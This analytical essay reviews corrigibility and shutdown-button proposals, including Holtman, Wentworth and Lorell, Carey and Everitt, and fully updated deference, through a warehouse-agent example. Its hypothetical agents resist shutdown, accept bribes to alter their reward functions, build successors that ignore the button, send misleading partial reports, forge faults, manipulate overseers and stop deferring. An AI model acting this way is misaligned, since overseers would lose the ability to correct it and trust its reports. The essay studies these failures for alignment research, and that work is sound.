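The simulated agent can also lose or change its own reward function. It usually protects the function, but it can be bribed. When a visitor offers it free petrol cars to delete the correction, it refuses four cars and accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the bribe has to be just over 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that a penalty this large makes the agent easier to extort. The agent would hand over two cars to someone who threatened to alter its reward function if it refused, even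 if the threat were barely credible.

The corrected agent shares a weakness with the coalition that gave a false report in exchange for one parcel. It will press or disable the button if doing so raises production by 1%. Holtman proposes building the factory so that tampering always reduces production.

The dispute in the comments is about successors. Holtman claims that the full design, which includes a second correction, meets all five conditions that Soares and colleagues set. The reply to the commenter, written after about an hour with the paper, is that the design "basically doesn't work" because, until the button is pressed, the agent plans as if it will pursue the old reward forever, and so it will build successors that ignore the button. The commenter answers that the first correction alone makes the agent indifferent between stoppable and unstoppable successors, that the second makes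 it prefer stoppable ones, and that this happens in the simulator.

The critic then proposes a test in which the agent starts by choosing between a machine that builds one petrol car per step forever and a machine that switches to electric cars after the button is pressed. The critic predicts that the agent with only the first correction will choose the machine that does not respond to the button, and expects, with less confidence, that the full design will do the same.

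Holtman's formula seems to support the first prediction. If the button is pressed with ten steps left, the correction makes the agent value those steps by the old reward. The agent then values the machine that ignores the button at 20 and the machine that switches at 10, so it is not indifferent between them. This calculation leaves out the second correction, so it doesn't settle whether the full design works. Holtman also reports, from later work, a case in which an agent meets all the conditions and is still less corrigible than people would like.

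The coalition passes this test. The task member plans as if there will be no press, so it expects the two machines to build the same cars. The shutdown member plans for a press and would lose 2 at every step with the machine that ignores the button, so it vetoes that machine. Holtman's agent has no second member, so it lacks this veto but also avoids the risk of a member stopping the factory until it gets its way.

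## A member whose goal is deference to the overseers

The do() operation keeps the members from manipulating the button by leaving the overseers out of their plans. As a result, neither member has a reason to keep the overseers informed or able to press. A member with the deference goal would have such a reason, because its score depends on the overseers. Whether it would also leave their decisions alone depends on what "deference" means. There are at least three versions:

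- the obedience goal: that the agent carry out the overseers' commands as given;
- the satisfaction goal: that the overseers get what they want;
- the free-choice goal: that the agent shut down when the overseers have chosen this freely and with good information, and not otherwise.

The next table follows from these definitions and is not a published result.

| Member's goal | Plans it vetoes | When it might hold up work | What it might push the coalition to do |
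|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Those that make commands hard to carry out | Until the overseers give a command | Steer the overseers towards easy commands |
| Satisfaction | Those it expects the overseers to dislike | Until the agent has consulted them, if it is unsure what they want | Change what the overseers want or notice |
| Free choice | Those that mislead or pressure the overseers, or that would outlast a shutdown they chose | Until the overseers know the relevant facts | Give the overseers real reasons to press, if it values a chosen shutdown above ordinary work |

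### Commands that are easy to obey

Suppose a crane develops a fault. If the agent reports it fully, the overseers will order it to shut down the whole warehouse within the hour, an order it can carry out 70% of the time. If the report mentions only the conveyor beside the crane, they will order the agent to stop that conveyor, which it can do 99% of the time. A member with the obedience goal expects 0.7 from the full report and 0.99 from the partial one. The task member also prefers the partial report, since only one conveyor stops. Both members therefore accept the partial report without either having to threaten the other.

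As with the compliance goal, the designer must decide how much the member values a week without commands. If the member values it less than an obeyed command, it has a reason to block work until the overseers give a command, however trivial. If the member values it more, it gains when the overseers can't reach the agent.

*Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, avoids this comparison by calling an agent obedient if it is certain to shut down when the do() operation sets the overseers' request to "shut down". Changing which requests arrive can't make the agent more obedient in this sense. But a member that cares only about this kind of obedience has no reason to make sure the overseers know what they are asking for. If an overseer requests shutdown because he misread a gauge, the agent shuts down without correcting him.

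Designers may not want the agent to obey every command. Thorstad states his requirements relative to specified circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behavior may vary from one to another. For example, a designer could exclude a button press by a visitor who wanders into the control room, but someone would have to write the list of exclusions.

### Wishes that are easy to satisfy

A member with the satisfaction goal would want the agent to correct the overseer who misread the gauge. If the member was unsure what the overseers wanted, it might veto a plan until the agent had asked them. But an agent can change people's wishes as well as satisfy them.

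Soares and colleagues give a deliberately oversimplified example of a system that maximises the internal satisfaction of all humans. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, then resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging. It is uncertain about what satisfies people and learns from them, but it does not treat their objection to the goal itself as a correction.

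In the warehouse, overseers may be more content if they never hear about faults. A member that measured their satisfaction by their contentment would approve a plan to stop reporting faults, and so would the task member.

Relying on people's considered judgement may not be safer. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's proposal imagines an AI that people reward for writing code in which they find no vulnerabilities. Once the AI can spot vulnerabilities that they can't, the reward no longer favours secure code over code whose flaws only a superintelligence would notice.

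One possible repair is to penalize the agent for deceiving people, blocking the button or building agents without one. Soares and colleagues expect such an agent to look for deceptions that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

For example, a warehouse agent that loses points for false reports could send true monthly averages that hide Tuesday's crane fault. If the designer extended the definition of a false report to cover such averages, the agent could mention the fault on page 200 of a long report. Soares and colleagues compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

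The same objection applies in part to the coalition, although Soares and colleagues do not discuss coalitions. A task member with an incentive to mislead the overseers is like the heating coil, and the deferential member's veto is like the refrigerating element. The task member gains by finding misleading plans that the deferential member doesn't recognise as misleading, so the veto protects the overseers only if the deferential member understands deception about as well as the task member does.

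### The button as a sensor

Another commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's proposal defends something close to the free-choice goal by treating the button as a sensor. A robot that mines diamonds might use a camera to find them. If it cares about diamonds and not camera images, it gains nothing by holding a picture of a diamond up to the camera. Similarly, the agent learns from the button that people have made a decision. If it cares about the decision, it gains nothing by pressing the button itself or tricking someone into pressing it.

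The commenter assigns the value to a whole sequence of events:

1. People find a problem in the AI.
2. They tell it to shut down.
3. It shuts down.
4. They repair or replace it.
5. They have a better AI.

Shutdown matters to this member only as a step towards a better AI. The commenter thinks other proposals have problems because they treat shutdown as a goal in itself and leave out what comes before and after it. If the agent fakes a press of the shutdown button, nobody has found a problem, so there is nothing to repair.

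If people want the AI off for good, the sequence can end with them glad that it obeyed and that they kept control. The commenter gives very low values to a war over the shutdown and to an AI that secretly manipulates people into not wanting a shutdown.

This goal handles the forged fault report better than the do() operation does. Wentworth and Lorell's shutdown member was indifferent to the forgery, so a rival firm could buy a forged report for the price of a parcel. A member with the free-choice goal loses if the overseers act on false information, so it vetoes the forgery. It also has a reason to keep the button working, because the agent can't learn from a broken button what people have decided.

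However, a real fault would give the overseers a real reason to press the shutdown button. If the member values a freely chosen shutdown followed by a repair more than an ordinary week, it gains when the agent develops faults. Overseers who press the button because a crane is dropping pallets are well informed about the crane. The commenter accepts that an AI might encourage people to find problems that need fixing, and doesn't consider that misaligned. But an AI that created the problems would be provoking its overseers.

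The commenter tries to exclude such cases with a rule about legitimate influence. The AI may affect the decision by doing its job well, and it may tell people when it thinks they are making a mistake, as long as it doesn't use superhuman persuasion. The utility function heavily penalises almost any other influence. This rule would forbid dropping pallets, but Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties for manipulation also applies to it unless the definition of legitimate influence has no gaps.

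### What counts as a free choice

The commenter agrees that a "free, genuine, and informed" choice is very hard to define and proposes assuming in the model that this problem has been solved separately. The commenter thinks that, with current technology, a designer might do better to ask a language model what counts as influence. Borderline cases are easy to find. For example, an agent could report every fault truthfully but send the most alarming reports at the end of a double shift, when tired overseers are most likely to press the button.

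Later in the thread, the commenter suggests that the agent should value outcomes as though it could not influence the decision to shut it down. It would assume a 50% chance that people make that decision in the next ten years, or about 0.13% a week, however many years have passed without one. If a broken button would lose 1,000 units of value when people needed it, the agent should give up as much as 1.3 units a week to keep the button working. Wentworth and Lorell's members have no such incentive, because each is certain what the button will do. The commenter still calls the idea "very bolted-on".

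Carey and Everitt replace the idea of a free choice with conditions on what the agent and the human do. An agent is "shutdown instructable", the standard mentioned in the second section, if it meets all three:

- Obedience: the agent and any subagents are certain to shut down if the human requests it.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, stopping has a higher expected utility for the human than carrying on.
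- Caution: if the agent shuts down, the human's expected utility is at least 0, which stands for a neutral outcome.

Caution prevents the agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. This tactic could otherwise work, because a vigilant human need not press the shutdown button if pressing it would do more harm than letting the agent continue.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, vigilance ensures that the human requests shutdown, and obedience ensures that the agent stops. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

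These conditions prevent the agent from using threats, deception or missing information to avoid a shutdown. They still allow the agent to influence the human's mood, preferences or other instructions if it does enough good to compensate. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. The agent could also manipulate the human into being vigilant.

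A more serious gap for a coalition is that a vigilant human may request shutdown more often than necessary. The following cases are derived from the definition and are not published results. An agent could forge a fault report, leading the overseers to press the shutdown button, and then stop without doing harm. If the overseers also press the button whenever they need to, the agent meets all three conditions of the definition.

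The conditions can even allow the coalition to withhold insulin. Suppose it delivers medicine for four days, which is worth 10 to the overseers, and then stops on Friday, which is worth -3 to them. The overseers always press the shutdown button in response, and human dispatchers take over. The agent obeys, the overseers are vigilant, and the total of 7 satisfies caution.

The definition of shutdown instructability concerns behaviour rather than intentions, which makes it easier to test. It also applies to an agent and a human together, so the same agent might be shutdown instructable with an alert overseer but not with a tired one.

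Carey and Everitt define a separate property, shutdown alignment, that is closer to the satisfaction goal. A shutdown-aligned agent stops whenever stopping would be better for the human, whether or not the human requests it. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she really wants, and does the opposite of what she says. The chatbot stops when it should, but if her values changed and she just wanted it to obey her, its behaviour would be worth −1 to her, versus 0 for shutdown. An agent can therefore satisfy people's present wishes and still leave them without control.

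Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that pursues a task subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. In a coalition, a deferential member could enforce those constraints with its veto. If it gave a score of 1 to every plan that met the constraints, including doing nothing, it would have no reason to hold out for concessions, because none could raise its score.

In practice, no plan is certain to meet the constraints. If overseers stay vigilant with 99.9% probability while the agent is idle and 99% probability while it works, a member that maximised this probability would veto all work. The designer would also have to know what is good for people to define vigilance and caution. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who knew this could simply build an agent to pursue it. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, but leave open whether these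 would be good enough.

### When the agent no longer needs to ask

Wentworth replied that the sensor argument is a standard approach with a known barrier, called fully updated deference. An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to defer to them because they know something it doesn't, but that reason disappears once it has learned what they know.

The following numbers are invented to show how this happens. Suppose a warehouse plan is worth 10 if the overseers really want it and −10 if they don't, and stopping is worth 0. The deferential member thinks the probability that they want it is p. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the member expects a value of 20p − 10. If the agent asks and the overseers never make mistakes, the member expects 10p. When p is 0.6, asking is worth 6 and going ahead is worth 2. When p is 0.99, asking is worth 9.9 and going ahead is worth 9.8, so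 the member won't support asking if doing so reduces the value by 0.2.

The member stops deferring sooner if the overseers make mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability e, letting them decide is worth 10(p − e), so the member defers rather than going ahead only if it considers its own chance of being wrong, 1 − p, greater than e. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly warns that deference weakens if the agent is overconfident or the human is irrational.

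An agent might also rely on information that the overseers don't have, such as a reading from a sensor inside a crane. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Garber and colleagues' result that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

The prospect of learning what the overseers want can make the agent resist shutdown before it has learned anything. Suppose the overseers are about to press the button because they dislike a plan. The member values shutdown at 0, but expects almost 10 if the agent avoids shutdown, studies the overseers for a month and then carries out a plan they want. So the member prefers to avoid shutdown now, while it is still unsure what they want.

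The agent may also learn the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this problem as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. In its example, people believe they have programmed an AI to pursue their preferences, but it plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Because the AI is unsure only about the colour, it would have reason to ask people about colours but not to listen when they object to the paperclips.

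The commenter who proposed the sensor argument thinks fully updated deference is mostly correct behaviour. A good reasoner never considers an error impossible, and it should allow for a malfunction that it can't detect, so it always has some reason to defer. The commenter also thinks a very capable and reliable AI should demand good evidence before it shuts down, so that a drunk, a criminal or a small child can't stop it by pressing a button.

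Wentworth answers that zero is the wrong threshold, because the AI would compare what it could learn by keeping people around with what it could gain from the resources they use. The commenter objects that any AI that had learned the basics of human values would know that people don't want to die. This is a good reply about extinction, but it doesn't help when the agent is deciding whether to skip a consultation. In the example above, asking always has some value, but that value does fall below what the agent gives up by asking.

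The commenter also argues that an AI that knew exactly what people wanted would know that they want machines to stop when told. Wentworth calls this "a pretty good argument" and says he held the same position for several years. He changed his mind because, if so, obedience would be part of human values, and a kind of agent that has trouble representing obedience would also have trouble representing those values. Another participant suggests it might be easier to point an AI at human values as a whole than to specify each part, but doubts that this would work.

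Another forum comment argues that strong evidence should make even a fully updated agent doubt its assumptions. If people give it thirty bits of evidence that they want it off for good reasons, a possibility it had put at about one in a billion, it should suspect that it has overlooked a hypothesis. This is sensible, but the designer would still have to build a member that could question its own account of what people want.

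### Deference without uncertainty, or as the only goal

Some recent work tries to make agents deferential without keeping them uncertain about what people want. According to *The Oversight Game*, the ranked reward signals in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* work without this uncertainty. The aim is an "amoral" safety target, meaning the agent stays open to correction without the designer having to encode all of human morality. The proposal also keeps the ban on an agent causing its own shutdown button to be pressed.

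*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown. It meets Carey and Everitt's obedience requirement but relies on the original goal to give the agent a reason to keep people informed and make shutdown harmless. In the warehouse, the original goal would be the task member's, and a member that only counts parcels has no reason to do either.

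Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making deference an AI's overriding goal. The AI would seek to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control it. Wilbin, introducing a podcast interview with Harms, explains that the idea is to remove competing goals because they give an AI reasons to resist shutdown. The task member's goal is one of these. Without it, the warehouse agent would ship parcels because the overseers had asked it to, and there would be no second member to bargain with or hold to ransom.

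Nobody appears to have tested this. In the interview, recorded in October 2025, Harms said there had been essentially no empirical follow-up, such as benchmarks, training runs or papers. Harms has also written that parts of the proposal may need a serious update.

It is also unclear whether training would produce stable deference. Paul Christiano argues that it might, because training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could produce an agent that corrects its own departures from corrigibility. *The Veto Variable* describes this argument but conjectures the opposite, while acknowledging that its conjecture holds only if the effects of such training do not carry over to new situations. It finds no result that settles the question.
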